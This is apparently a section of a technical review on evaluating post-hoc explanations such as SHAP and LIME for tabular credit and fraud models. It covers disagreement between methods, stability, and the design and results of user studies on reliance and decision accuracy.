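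Under SHAP, the models' top features differed in only 10% to 12% of comparisons, and under LIME in at most 3%. The agreement under LIME might mean that the same feature dominates in every model, or that LIME averages away the differences between them. Spieker and colleagues leave this open. All 16 housing models were boosted trees, so the top features might have differed more often among more varied models.

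### Switching the explanation method

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 22 of whom almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction. Twenty-one had often seen the methods disagree. They judged disagreement by whether the top features, their order and their signs differed, and nearly all said the raw values weren't comparable. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. Spearman's rank correlation and the share of feature pairs in the same order are already familiar. The other four apply to the top k features, and the table gives these four for the slopes and contributions of the original credit model, with k = 3.

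| Measure | What it gives | Slopes against contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top-k features that both lists contain | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that also have the same rank | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both lists contain with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same rank and sign | 1/3 |

Feature agreement is perfect here only because there are three features to choose from. On real data, Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. The researchers used enough samples for LIME to converge and computed the Shapley values exactly, so sampling error can't explain the disagreement. Disagreement was generally worse on the German credit data, which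 has more features.

The gradient-based methods fell into two groups. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but methods from different groups disagreed strongly. Much of this disagreement arises because the first group estimates slopes and the second estimates contributions, as in the credit example. Sarpong and Commey argue that we can learn about two methods from their disagreement only if both use the same baseline, the same rule for absent features and the same perturbations. They advise first checking that both methods explain the same output and divide the table into the same features.

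Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations to 25 people, about half from industry and half from universities, and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option, and gradient × input 7.0%. The most common reasons they gave were that one method had better theory or was newer (33%) and that one explanation matched their intuition better (32%). Relying on intuition is risky because an explanation that reveals a model's reliance on the wrong features will often look implausible.

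In the study's best-known result, 86% of responses described arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements. These responses came from the 14 participants who said they encountered such disagreements at work. Half of them had personal rules, 36% had no method, and 14% would measure faithfulness.

Later work tries to reduce disagreement between explanation methods or to find its source. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) changes the model by making agreement between the methods a training goal. This spares users from choosing between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be wrong, so the trained model's explanations still need to be tested for faithfulness. *GRANITE* (2026) instead traces disagreement to how methods replace absent features and how they treat interactions, then looks for regions of the data where the explanations agree. In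 the lender's interaction model, borrowers with the same number of late payments would form such a region, because among them the interaction only makes the line for debt steeper.

### Making explanations more stable

More samples reduce rerun noise, but random error falls only with the square root of the sample size. Suppose the applicant's contributions are 1.2 for debt and 1.0 for late payments, and the rerun error in the gap of 0.2 has a standard deviation of 0.2. About 16% of runs will then put late payments first. Averaging four runs halves the error and cuts this to about 2%. If the true gap were 0.02, reaching 2% would take about 400 runs, and it would be more sensible to report a tie.

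In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, raising the number of background cases from 100 to 1,600 cut the share of run pairs with different sets of top-three features from 49% to 19% on Give Me Some Credit. Even with 100 background cases, though, one run covering 9,000 borrowers took about a day on a data-centre graphics processor, or nearly ten seconds per borrower.

Choosing the background data more carefully helped only somewhat. With a compression method that picks representative cases, the top features changed 32.0% of the time, down from 42.9%. Summarising the data by cluster centres removed most of the variation between runs. For a decision tree, however, 89% of the explanations then had a different top three from those computed with the full training data, compared with 6% when the background cases were random. Fixing the random seed also makes explanations repeatable without making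 them more accurate, because it reuses one arbitrary draw.

Exact computation is better when it is available. A lender that uses boosted trees can run TreeSHAP with a fixed, documented background, and a lender that uses an EBM can read off its terms. Neither explanation will vary between reruns. For other models with about ten features, KernelSHAP can evaluate every feature set, so the lender only has to choose the background.

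When sampling is unavoidable, the lender can report how much the explanation varies. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* suggests listing each feature's median attribution over five runs, the range of its values and ranks, and how often it ranked in the top three. For the German applicant with the 94% risk, savings status had a median of 0.055, a range of 0.028 to 0.065, and ranks from first to fourth. With this much variation, calling savings status the main reason would be premature.

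These ranges cover only the randomness that the reruns included. Five runs on one model don't show how the explanation would change if the model were retrained. An EBM's exact terms don't vary between reruns, even if they would change a lot with new training data. To measure the variation from retraining, the lender has to train several models of similar accuracy and report the spread of their explanations separately from the rerun noise.

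## Designing a user study of usefulness

A researcher can test faithfulness and stability without recruiting anyone, but usefulness concerns what people do with an explanation, so testing it requires an experiment with people. The researcher has to choose the task, participants, comparison arms (groups that see different displays), outcomes and analysis, and a poor choice of any of these can change the result.

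User studies of explanations are rare. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found 128 papers with a human evaluation, 0.7% of those it searched. Many of the 128 used weak tests, such as asking participants "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?"

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels of evaluation:

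- Application-grounded: the intended users do the real task, such as loan officers deciding on applications.
- Human-grounded: people, often without expertise, do a simplified version of the task.
- Functionally grounded: no people take part, and a formal measure stands in for the quality of the explanation.

All the faithfulness and stability tests in the earlier sections are functionally grounded. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend such tests mainly when the kind of explanation has already worked with people, when the method is still in development, or when an experiment with people would be unethical. Human-grounded studies are cheaper than application-grounded ones and suit general questions, such as which explanations people can follow under time pressure. Only an application-grounded study directly shows whether a lender's staff make better loans with the explanations.

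### Choosing the task

| Task | Question for the participant | What decides the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output (forward simulation) | Will the model refuse this applicant? | The model's output |
| Predict the output after a change (counterfactual simulation) | Will it still refuse if late payments fall from 2 to 1? | The model's new output |
| Spot errors | Is this refusal a mistake? | The borrower's real outcome, or a known flaw |
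| Make the decision | Would you lend to this person? | Whether the borrower repaid |
| Find a way to be accepted | What should this applicant change? | The model's output after the change |

The last task is easy to score, because the researcher can run the model on whatever the participant proposes. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 0.5. In the original credit model, the applicant has log-odds of 1.5. Reducing debt to the average lowers the log-odds to 0.3, a probability of 0.57, so the lender still refuses. If late payments also fall from 2 to 1, the probability drops to 0.45 and the lender accepts.

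Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, distinguish two kinds of task. People can do intrinsic tasks, such as checking whether an output follows from a stated rule, using the explanation alone. Extrinsic tasks, such as spotting a model's mistakes, also require facts about the world. They are closer to what most users care about, but they are harder to test because participants bring different knowledge. The researchers chose an intrinsic task about aliens with invented diets and medicines, so that participants' own tastes or medical knowledge could not affect the answers.

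The task also has to fit what the explanation measures. A counterfactual simulation with small changes to the inputs would favour slopes over contributions, much as the automatic test PGI did.

### Participants and comparison arms

Most studies recruit people with no experience of the task. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of when people follow AI advice and found that 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of credit-limit decisions, 81% of participants said they were less than moderately familiar with how such applications work. Novices are acceptable for testing a notice that ordinary customers will read, but their results are a poor guide to how useful an explanation would be to loan officers. Like the fraud analysts in the study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, loan officers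 may have information that the model lacks and can use an explanation to see what it has missed.

A decision study needs at least three arms:

- Data only: the applicant's record.
- Data and score: the record and the model's prediction.
- Data, score and explanation: the same display with the explanation added.

The difference between the first two arms is the effect of the prediction, and the difference between the last two is the effect of the explanation. *OpenHEXAI* (Ma, Lai and colleagues, 2024) provides free software for running studies on tabular data with these arms built in. A study that compares an EBM with a boosted ensemble needs a score-only arm for each model, since the two models' predictions may differ. Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest comparing machine-made explanations with ones written by people. An arm with random attributions would show whether any bar chart next to the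 score has the same effect as the real explanation.

### Measuring reliance as well as accuracy

Two groups can make equally accurate decisions while using the model differently. Suppose each group judges 100 cases, each with two possible answers, and the model is right on 80 of them.

| | Score only | Score and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the model when it is right (80 cases) | 76 | 68 |
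| Follows the model when it is wrong (20 cases) | 16 | 8 |
| Correct decisions | 76 + 4 = 80 | 68 + 12 = 80 |
| Over-reliance (share of wrong predictions followed) | 80% | 40% |
| Under-reliance (share of right predictions rejected) | 5% | 15% |

The explanation halved over-reliance but also made people reject more correct predictions, and the two effects cancelled out. If approving a bad loan costs far more than refusing a good one, the lender also needs to know which kinds of mistakes each group made.

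Published over-reliance rates don't all use the same denominator. Ma and colleagues divide by all cases, which would give the groups above rates of 16% and 8%. On German credit data, their participants who saw the score without an explanation had an over-reliance rate of 23.4%. The model was wrong on about 32.5% of cases, so these participants agreed with roughly 72% of its errors. But people who never saw the model's predictions made the same mistakes as the model on about 59% of the cases it got wrong.

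To separate influence from coincidence, a researcher can ask for an answer before showing the prediction and for a final answer afterwards. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) then use two measures:

relative AI reliance = switches to the model's correct answer / cases where the person was wrong at first and the model was right

relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept / cases where the person was right at first and the model was wrong

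Suppose a loan officer initially disagrees with the model on 30 cases, and the model is right on 18 of them. The officer switches to the model's answer on 12 of those 18, and on 6 of the 12 where the model is wrong. Relative AI reliance is the share of the 18 on which the officer switched, 12/18 or 0.67. Relative self-reliance is the share of the 12 on which the officer didn't switch, 6/12 or 0.5. An officer who always switched would score 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second.

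Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this two-step procedure. Asking for a first answer makes people think harder. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, cite an experiment in which people decided most accurately when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the model's. Results obtained with this procedure may therefore not apply to an office where staff see the model's score straight away.

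*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares participants with an ideal decision-maker who accepts the model's advice equally often, but in the cases where accepting it is most likely to help. If participants do worse than this benchmark, they are following the model in the wrong cases, and telling them to trust it more, or trust it less, would not fix that.

### Calculating the sample size

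Suppose the lender wants to detect a rise in correct decisions from 70% with the score alone to 75% with an explanation. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size), each arm needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.70 and p₂ = 0.75, n is about 1,250 independent decisions. Decisions by the same person aren't independent, because some people are better at the task than others. If each person makes m decisions and the correlation between them is ρ, the researcher has to multiply n by:

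1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 decisions per person and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so each arm needs about 2,430 decisions, or 122 people. At a correlation of 0.2, each arm needs about 300 people. Asking each person for more decisions reduces the number of people needed, but at a correlation of 0.05 each arm still needs about 62 people, however many decisions each person makes.

A study large enough to compare accuracy can easily be too small to compare over-reliance, because only the cases the model gets wrong count towards over-reliance. If the model is wrong on four of the 20 cases, detecting a fall in over-reliance from 50% to 45% takes about 450 people per arm at the same correlation of 0.05.

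Many researchers instead choose a sample size that can detect a generic "medium" effect. *Explanation Navigator* arrived at 318 people in six arms this way, and *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) arrived at 286 people for a study of loan decisions. Readers can't tell from a generic effect size how many extra correct decisions the study could detect, or whether a lender would care about them.

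The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) first decided how large a difference would be meaningful. According to the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), its researchers consulted policy and academic experts and settled on 5 percentage points. They assumed a baseline of 50%, corrected for comparing three explanations with a control, and recruited 2,215 people per arm. The study could detect a smaller difference, just under 2 points, because they analysed each person's score over five cases, which varies less than a single yes-or-no answer.

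Pilot data help in choosing a sample size, but estimates from small pilots are rough. Ma and colleagues used results from about 30 people per arm to estimate that a study of accuracy would need 154 participants on German credit data and 22,395 on a dataset about reoffending. The second figure is so large because accuracy on that dataset hardly differed between arms, ranging from 53% to 58%.

A pilot can also show whether an explanation gives people useful information they don't already have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed a study in which people judged the sentiment of texts, and found that the explanations contained little useful information beyond what people got from the text and the prediction, so it was unsurprising that they barely helped. The paper suggests testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply the information those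 people miss.

The analysis has to allow for differences between people and between cases. A common choice is a mixed-effects logistic regression:

log-odds of a correct decision = arm effect + person effect + case effect

The person effect accounts for differences in skill and the case effect for differences in difficulty, so neither is attributed to the explanation. Adding people can't make up for a shortage of cases or explanations. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) tested whether automatic scores match people's judgements, but it used only 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, so it had 80% power to detect only correlations of at least 0.5.

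### Proxy tasks and ratings

Buçinca and colleagues showed that switching from a simulation task to a real decision can reverse which explanation people prefer. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, with advice from a simulated AI on whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. For half of the meals, the explanation was a set of four similar meals, and for the other half it was a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

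In the proxy task, 183 people knew the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no help from the AI, 19 saw only its advice, and 65 saw both advice and explanations.

| Result | Proxy task: similar meals | Proxy task: ingredients | Decision task: similar meals | Decision task: ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
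| Share who trusted this version more | 58% | 42% | 35% | 65% |
| Share who preferred this version | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong (decision task) or its explanation was (proxy task) | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

From the proxy task, a designer would have expected users to prefer the similar meals, and would not have learned that people caught more errors with one explanation than with the other. Ratings in the decision task would also have misled the designer, since people preferred the ingredient lists but caught fewer errors with them. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making their own decision can skip it. When 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar meals, as in the proxy task. Talking through each decision may have made them study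 the explanations more closely, but the group was also small and mostly graduate students.

Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. The finding about catching errors is fairly strong because each person used both explanations. Their finding that explanations raised overall accuracy from 68% to 74% (p = 0.02) is weaker because the test treats 2,016 decisions by 84 people as independent. If decisions by the same person had a correlation of 0.05, the p-value would be about 0.12.

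The FCA's experiment on credit decisions shows the same problem with ratings. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, asked 8,860 UK adults to accept or challenge five credit decisions and paid them for each correct answer. The control group saw a list of all the available data. Other groups saw the factors the algorithm had used, with their importance and direction, and some of these groups also saw background data or the exact decision rule.

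| Outcome | All data (control) | Factors | Factors and background data | Factors, background data and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements over five cases | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Noticed that the algorithm had ignored a high income | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |
| Knew which change was most likely to get an applicant accepted | 67% | 85% | 83% | 85% |

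People who saw more about the algorithm's reasoning felt more confident but judged its decisions less accurately. Belton and colleagues suggest that these people checked whether the algorithm had followed its rule rather than whether the rule was sensible. But the same explanations helped people work out what an applicant should change. A lender could therefore conclude that showing the decision rule is harmful or helpful, depending on which task it tested.

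### Missing arms and leaked answers

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) asked 300 people to predict either income from census records or reoffending from COMPAS data. The explanations were anchors, which are short rules that nearly guarantee the model's prediction. On the census data, people who saw a prediction and an explanation were clearly more accurate than people who saw neither (p < 0.001). But people who saw only the prediction were also more accurate than those who saw neither (p < 0.01), and adding the explanation made no significant difference (p = 0.28). Without the score-only arm, the study would have led to the wrong conclusion that the explanation improved accuracy.

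The study may have been too small to detect a benefit from the explanations. With 50 people per arm and scores as spread out as those of the COMPAS group without AI, it could reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more between two arms.

The FCA's study had no arm without an explanation. Belton and colleagues thought it would be uninformative to ask people to judge a decision without telling them how the lender had made it. However, participants in such an arm would still have seen the applicant's profile and the outcome. Without it, the experiment shows that some explanations worked less well than a list of data, but not whether any of them worked better than no explanation.

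Explanations can also reveal the answer in a simulation task. A LIME display may include the predicted probability, so anyone who sees it can state the model's output without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, prevented this by explaining one set of cases and testing people on others, or on altered versions of the explained cases. Participants predicted the model's outputs before and after seeing explanations. They also had to answer every question, so that a method couldn't score well by covering only easy cases.

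On census data, LIME raised the share of correct predictions by 11 points from an average of about 71%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 20 points. None of the four other methods had a clear effect. The LIME result is encouraging, but its p-value of 0.014, the only one of ten below 0.05, wouldn't survive a strict correction for ten comparisons. Practice could also have contributed because people saw the same cases twice, though one method's users improved by only 0.3 points. Ratings were again a weak guide to usefulness, as people's scores for an explanation didn't clearly predict whether they would get the next answer right.

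### Choosing representative cases

Hase and Bansal chose the forward-simulation cases so that the model was wrong on half of them. This balance suits a simulation task. The census model was right 83% of the time, so on unbalanced cases someone who knew the true incomes could have predicted most of its outputs without understanding it. In a decision task, the same balance can change which display performs better. The next table applies the two groups' habits from the 100-case example to models of different accuracy.

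| Share of cases the model gets right | Correct decisions, score only | Correct decisions, score and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 75% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 95% | 91% | 84% |

Someone who tested the explanation on cases with many model errors would recommend it, even if staff would make worse decisions when using it with a 95% accurate model. Seeing many errors might also make participants more suspicious of the model, so they may behave differently in normal use.

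The study's arms need equally difficult cases. Alufaisan and colleagues drew 50 cases at random for each participant, and the model's accuracy on those cases explained about 28% of the variation in participants' own accuracy. Using the same cases in every arm removes this source of noise.

In the FCA's experiment, three of the five decisions were wrong, each with a different kind of error. Adding the factors, background data and rule barely changed how people judged the correct decisions, but lowered their success on the three wrong ones by about 12 points on average, so overall success fell by about 7 points. If only one decision in ten had been wrong, with the same mix of errors, the overall loss would have been about 1 point. The experiment also had only one case of each kind of error, so it can't show how far the results depend on unusual details, such as an applicant who earns £280,000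 but has a total credit limit of £2,000.

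## Whether post-hoc explanations help people decide

Most experiments with LIME and SHAP on tabular data have found no clear effect on how accurately people decide. A few have found large gains, but many of the experiments were too small to detect a modest gain.

### Fraud analysts at work

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested explanations on professionals doing their real job. Three fraud analysts reviewed 1,300 payments to an online retailer, about half of them fraudulent, and approved or declined each one. The retailer's model, a variant of the random forest, had given every payment a score too uncertain for an automatic decision.

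The analysts first worked with the payment data alone, then with the model's score added, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanation came from LIME, TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter, which is based on the Saabas method. All three showed six features in the same format.

| Display | Payments | Accuracy | Share of fraud caught | Share of honest payments declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
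| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

The analysts were most accurate with the data alone. Adding the score cut their accuracy by 11 points (p = 0.08). Jesus and colleagues call this difference significant because they used a 10% threshold.

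Part of this drop comes from a difference in how many payments were fraudulent. Judging from the percentages, the share was about 46% in the data-only stage and 53% in the score stage. The analysts approved most payments in both stages, so they made more mistakes when there was more fraud. If half the payments in every stage had been fraudulent and the analysts had kept the same habits, their accuracy would have been 60.1% with data alone, 52.7% with the score and 59.5% with SHAP. The score still seems to hurt accuracy, but SHAP and the data alone give nearly the same result.

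Accuracy was 5 to 9 points higher with each of the three explanations than with the score alone, but none of these gains was statistically significant. Jesus and colleagues had chosen the sample size to detect a difference of 15 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller but useful benefit. They also treated the payments as independent in their tests, although only three people made all the decisions.

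The time savings are statistically clearer but harder to interpret. Every analyst went through the stages in the same order, so practice may have made them faster by the time they saw the score. Reviews didn't get consistently faster in the explanation stage, perhaps because reading the explanations took up any time that further practice saved.

The analysts' opinions were again a poor guide to their performance. They rated TreeInterpreter most positively and decided fastest with it, but their decisions were less accurate than with either of the other two explanations. They were least likely to say that LIME had sped them up, probably because its explanations were repetitive. LIME used only 34 of the 111 features, and one feature appeared in 90% of its explanations.

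Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) redesigned this experiment in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. They removed several simplifications that had made the original task unlike the analysts' normal work, and found no evidence that the explanations were useful. They concluded that seemingly minor design choices can determine whether an explanation method appears to help.

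### A large gain on German credit data

The most favourable result for SHAP comes from the OpenHEXAI experiment by Ma and colleagues. They recruited 371 people, about 30 for each display, and asked each to judge 20 cases. Some judged loan applicants from the German credit data, and others judged whether former prisoners would reoffend. The predictions came from neural networks.

| Display | Accuracy, German credit | Accuracy, reoffending |
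|---|---|---|
| Data only | 49.7% | 53.3% |
| Data and prediction | 62.4% | 54.5% |
| Data, prediction and LIME | 60.2% | 58.0% |
| Data, prediction and SHAP | 75.8% | 57.0% |
| Data, prediction and SmoothGrad | 55.2% | 52.8% |
| Data, prediction and integrated gradients | 73.7% | 56.8% |
| Model without a person | 67.5% | 59.5% |

On the credit data, people who saw SHAP explanations were more accurate than both the model and people who saw only its predictions. Most of their gain over the prediction-only group came from rejecting fewer correct predictions (6.5% instead of 21%). They also followed fewer wrong predictions (61% instead of 72%).

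A gain of 13 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if decisions by the same person had a correlation of 0.2, the p-value would be about 0.02, before correcting for the four explanation methods tested. The reason SHAP helped is less clear. The SHAP group apparently took less than 4 seconds per case, the shortest time of any group, which leaves little time to study a bar chart and look for mistakes in the prediction.

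The results don't establish that contributions, which SHAP reports, are better for this task than slopes, which SmoothGrad reports. Like SHAP, integrated gradients did well, and they seem to have been computed as slopes in *OpenXAI*, where Ma and colleagues got their explanation methods. On the reoffending data, no group beat the model.

Accuracy rose with SHAP, but so did the gap between men and women in the share of positive cases that people identified. The gap was 17 points with the prediction alone and 29 points with SHAP, close to the model's own gap of 30. People who reject fewer of a model's predictions are likely to reproduce more of its uneven treatment of different groups.

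Trust didn't follow accuracy. On a five-point scale, the LIME group gave the credit model's predictions the highest average trust rating, 3.57, and the integrated-gradients group gave the lowest, 2.90, although the second group was 13 points more accurate. (Ma and colleagues' text names SHAP as having the lowest over-reliance on the credit data and the highest on the reoffending data, but their results table shows integrated gradients and SmoothGrad in those places.)

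### Predicting a model from LIME and SHAP

People who understand a model from its explanations should be able to predict what it will do next. Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues tested this in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) with 46 people who had a background in data science or machine learning. LIME explanations were shown to 24 of them and SHAP explanations to the other 22. The model classified Boston homes as low, medium or high priced. The researchers replaced the feature names with codes such as F1 because people in a trial run had relied on what they knew about crime or schools instead of reading the explanations.

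Each participant studied explanations of the model's predictions for three homes, one from each price class, then predicted the model's output for two new homes. The model had misclassified both new homes, so knowing the housing market wouldn't help. Participants then studied explanations for homes near the boundary between classes, including misclassified ones, and answered the same questions again.

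| Correct predictions of the model's output | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| After three ordinary explanations | 20 of 48 (42%) | 15 of 44 (34%) |
| After explanations of errors and borderline cases | 31 of 48 (65%) | 23 of 44 (52%) |

Random guessing among three classes would be right 33% of the time, so the ordinary explanations gave people little ability to predict these errors. Jalali and colleagues conclude that showing people explanations of errors and borderline cases improves their understanding. But people saw the same two test homes twice, and the extra examples may only have alerted them that the model makes mistakes. A group that saw the extra homes without explanations would have separated the effect of the explanations from these other effects.

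The interviews point to problems with the displays. LIME describes a feature by a range, such as F1 between 0.26 and 0.36, which gave people a threshold to apply to a new home. However, the ranges differed between homes of the same class, which confused many participants. The scale of SHAP's plots changed from case to case, so a tiny contribution could get a long bar. A fixed scale would solve that without changing the SHAP values.

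### Eight versions of SHAP

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on SHAP in 2026. Several of them work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, as did most of Jesus's team. Of the 37 participants, five were professional fraud analysts and about half rated their knowledge of machine learning as high. The 3,735 case reviews covered four public datasets (maternal health, income and two kinds of credit) and one private dataset of card payments. The models were logistic regression and LightGBM.

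Each participant saw several versions of SHAP in random order, and cases without an explanation. The bar chart showed only the four largest attributions. After deciding whether each case was a risk, the participant rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and called the explanation clear or confusing.

The analysis used mixed-effects models, and the results are odds ratios. The ratios for accuracy and confidence compare each version with giving no explanation, so a ratio above 1 means better odds of a correct decision or of higher confidence. The ratios for clarity compare each version with the average explanation.

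| Source of an absent feature's value | Deletion AUC (low is better) | Insertion AUC (high is better) | Odds ratio, accuracy | Odds ratio, clarity | Odds ratio, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.11 | 0.88 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| The feature's mean | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform random values | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Other cases (marginal) | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
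| Other cases, each feature drawn separately | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Similar cases (conditional) | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Altered cases with a different prediction | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Cases with scores in a chosen range | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

No version significantly changed accuracy, and the eight odds ratios average about 0.95, so there is no sign of a general benefit. But the estimates are imprecise because the 3,735 reviews were divided among nine conditions. For the version with the highest accuracy, the 95% interval for the odds ratio, calculated from the standard errors, is about 0.8 to 1.7.

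If reviewers get a case right 75% of the time without an explanation, an odds ratio of 0.8 would lower that to about 71%, and one of 1.7 would raise it to about 84%. The 5-point gain that the FCA had treated as meaningful would raise it to 80%, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.33. The intervals rule out a gain of that size for only three versions: the marginal one, the one with uniform random values, and the one that uses cases with scores in a chosen range. For the other five, a gain of that size is still possible, as is a loss.

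The evidence on confidence is stronger. Three versions multiplied the odds of higher confidence by about 1.5 to 1.6, and all three results remain statistically significant after correction for eight comparisons. If reviewers would otherwise have marked 40% of their decisions as strong, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise this to about 51%.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. Their results are a reason to worry about it, but higher confidence doesn't show that reviewers followed wrong advice, since a reviewer might become more confident while rejecting the score. A direct test of automation bias would have to measure how often reviewers follow wrong advice.

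The two versions of the explanations that raised reviewers' confidence the most were also among the least accurate. To get explanations within milliseconds, the researchers trained neural networks to estimate the SHAP values, then compared the estimates with a slower and more precise calculation. The two methods agreed on the most important feature only 53% of the time for the version based on altered cases and 63% for the conditional version. Reviewers may therefore often have felt surer after seeing the wrong main reason.

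None of the explanations clearly saved time either. The versions based on zero and on uniform random values made the median review 16% and 11% slower, respectively. Reviewers got much faster as they worked through more cases, which supports the suspicion that practice contributed to the time savings in the 2021 experiment. The professional analysts were faster than the other participants but no more accurate. There were only five of them, too few to show much about how professionals respond to each version.

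### Do faithfulness scores predict usefulness?

In this experiment, the versions that did best on faithfulness tests were the most confusing to people. Using zero as the baseline gave the best deletion score and the lowest odds of a "clear" rating. The version with the best insertion score came second to last on clarity, although it concentrated its attributions on the fewest features. The version that people found clearest had unremarkable scores on both tests. Developers often choose an explanation method by its faithfulness scores, assuming that a higher-scoring method will be more useful to people.

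Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also tested case by case whether an explanation's scores predicted its clarity or the reviewer's confidence, after allowing for the difficulty of the case. None of the standard measures had the expected positive association. Explanations that concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower confidence, although designers usually assume that short explanations are easier to use.

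These results are a good reason not to use a deletion score in place of asking people, but they are weaker evidence that faithfulness doesn't matter. The case-by-case analysis predicted ratings, which have often been misleading, rather than correct decisions. The eight versions are also all based on Shapley values, and each measures something slightly different, so the experiment compared mostly reasonable explanations. It did not include random attributions as a control.

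How clear an explanation is may depend more on which features it mentions than on how the method calculates their values. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) asked people how well they understood each feature in two datasets, one on customers leaving a telecoms company and one on signs of smoking. They then trained one random forest on the five most informative features and another on five that were both informative and easy to understand. The two forests were almost equally accurate. In the smoking data, the second forest used age and weight instead of a liver enzyme and serum creatinine.

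Sixty people compared written SHAP explanations from the two forests side by side. They had an estimated 65% chance of choosing the explanation with easier features for the telecoms data, and 72% for the smoking data. But when 59 other people rated the explanations one at a time, on a scale from 10 to 50, the ratings differed by 1.0 and 0.1 points, and neither difference was significant. The familiar features seem to make explanations somewhat easier to understand, but Rossberg and colleagues didn't test whether these features improve decisions.

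### Explanations for the people affected

A fraud analyst wants to predict an outcome, while a refused applicant may want to know whether the lender made a mistake. In a UK experiment, Belton and colleagues asked people to imagine themselves as the applicant and tested whether they could recognise such mistakes.

The study's model was a small decision tree. Although the study didn't test LIME or SHAP by name, some groups saw lists of factors that resemble a SHAP chart, which also shows which features mattered and in which direction. One group saw the decision rule, which is a built-in explanation.

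The effect depended on the type of mistake. In one case, the lender's data showed a debt-collection account that the applicant had never had. People challenged this refusal 92% of the time when they saw the full list of data and 94% of the time when they saw the list of factors. The shorter list probably made the wrong entry easier to notice.

In another case, the tree refused an applicant because of debt-collection accounts and ignored an income of £180,000 and low use of available credit. The refusal was challenged by 77% of people who saw all the data, 71% of those who saw the factors and 59% of those who also saw the rule. Every group could see the applicant's profile, but a list of the factors a model used doesn't direct people to the ones it ignored. A SHAP chart has the same limitation, because an ignored feature gets a value of zero and usually drops off the chart.

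Whether this second refusal was a mistake also depends partly on the definition of a mistake. Belton and colleagues counted a refusal as wrong when it didn't match their own prediction of who would miss a payment, so a participant who accepted the tree's reasoning wasn't necessarily careless.

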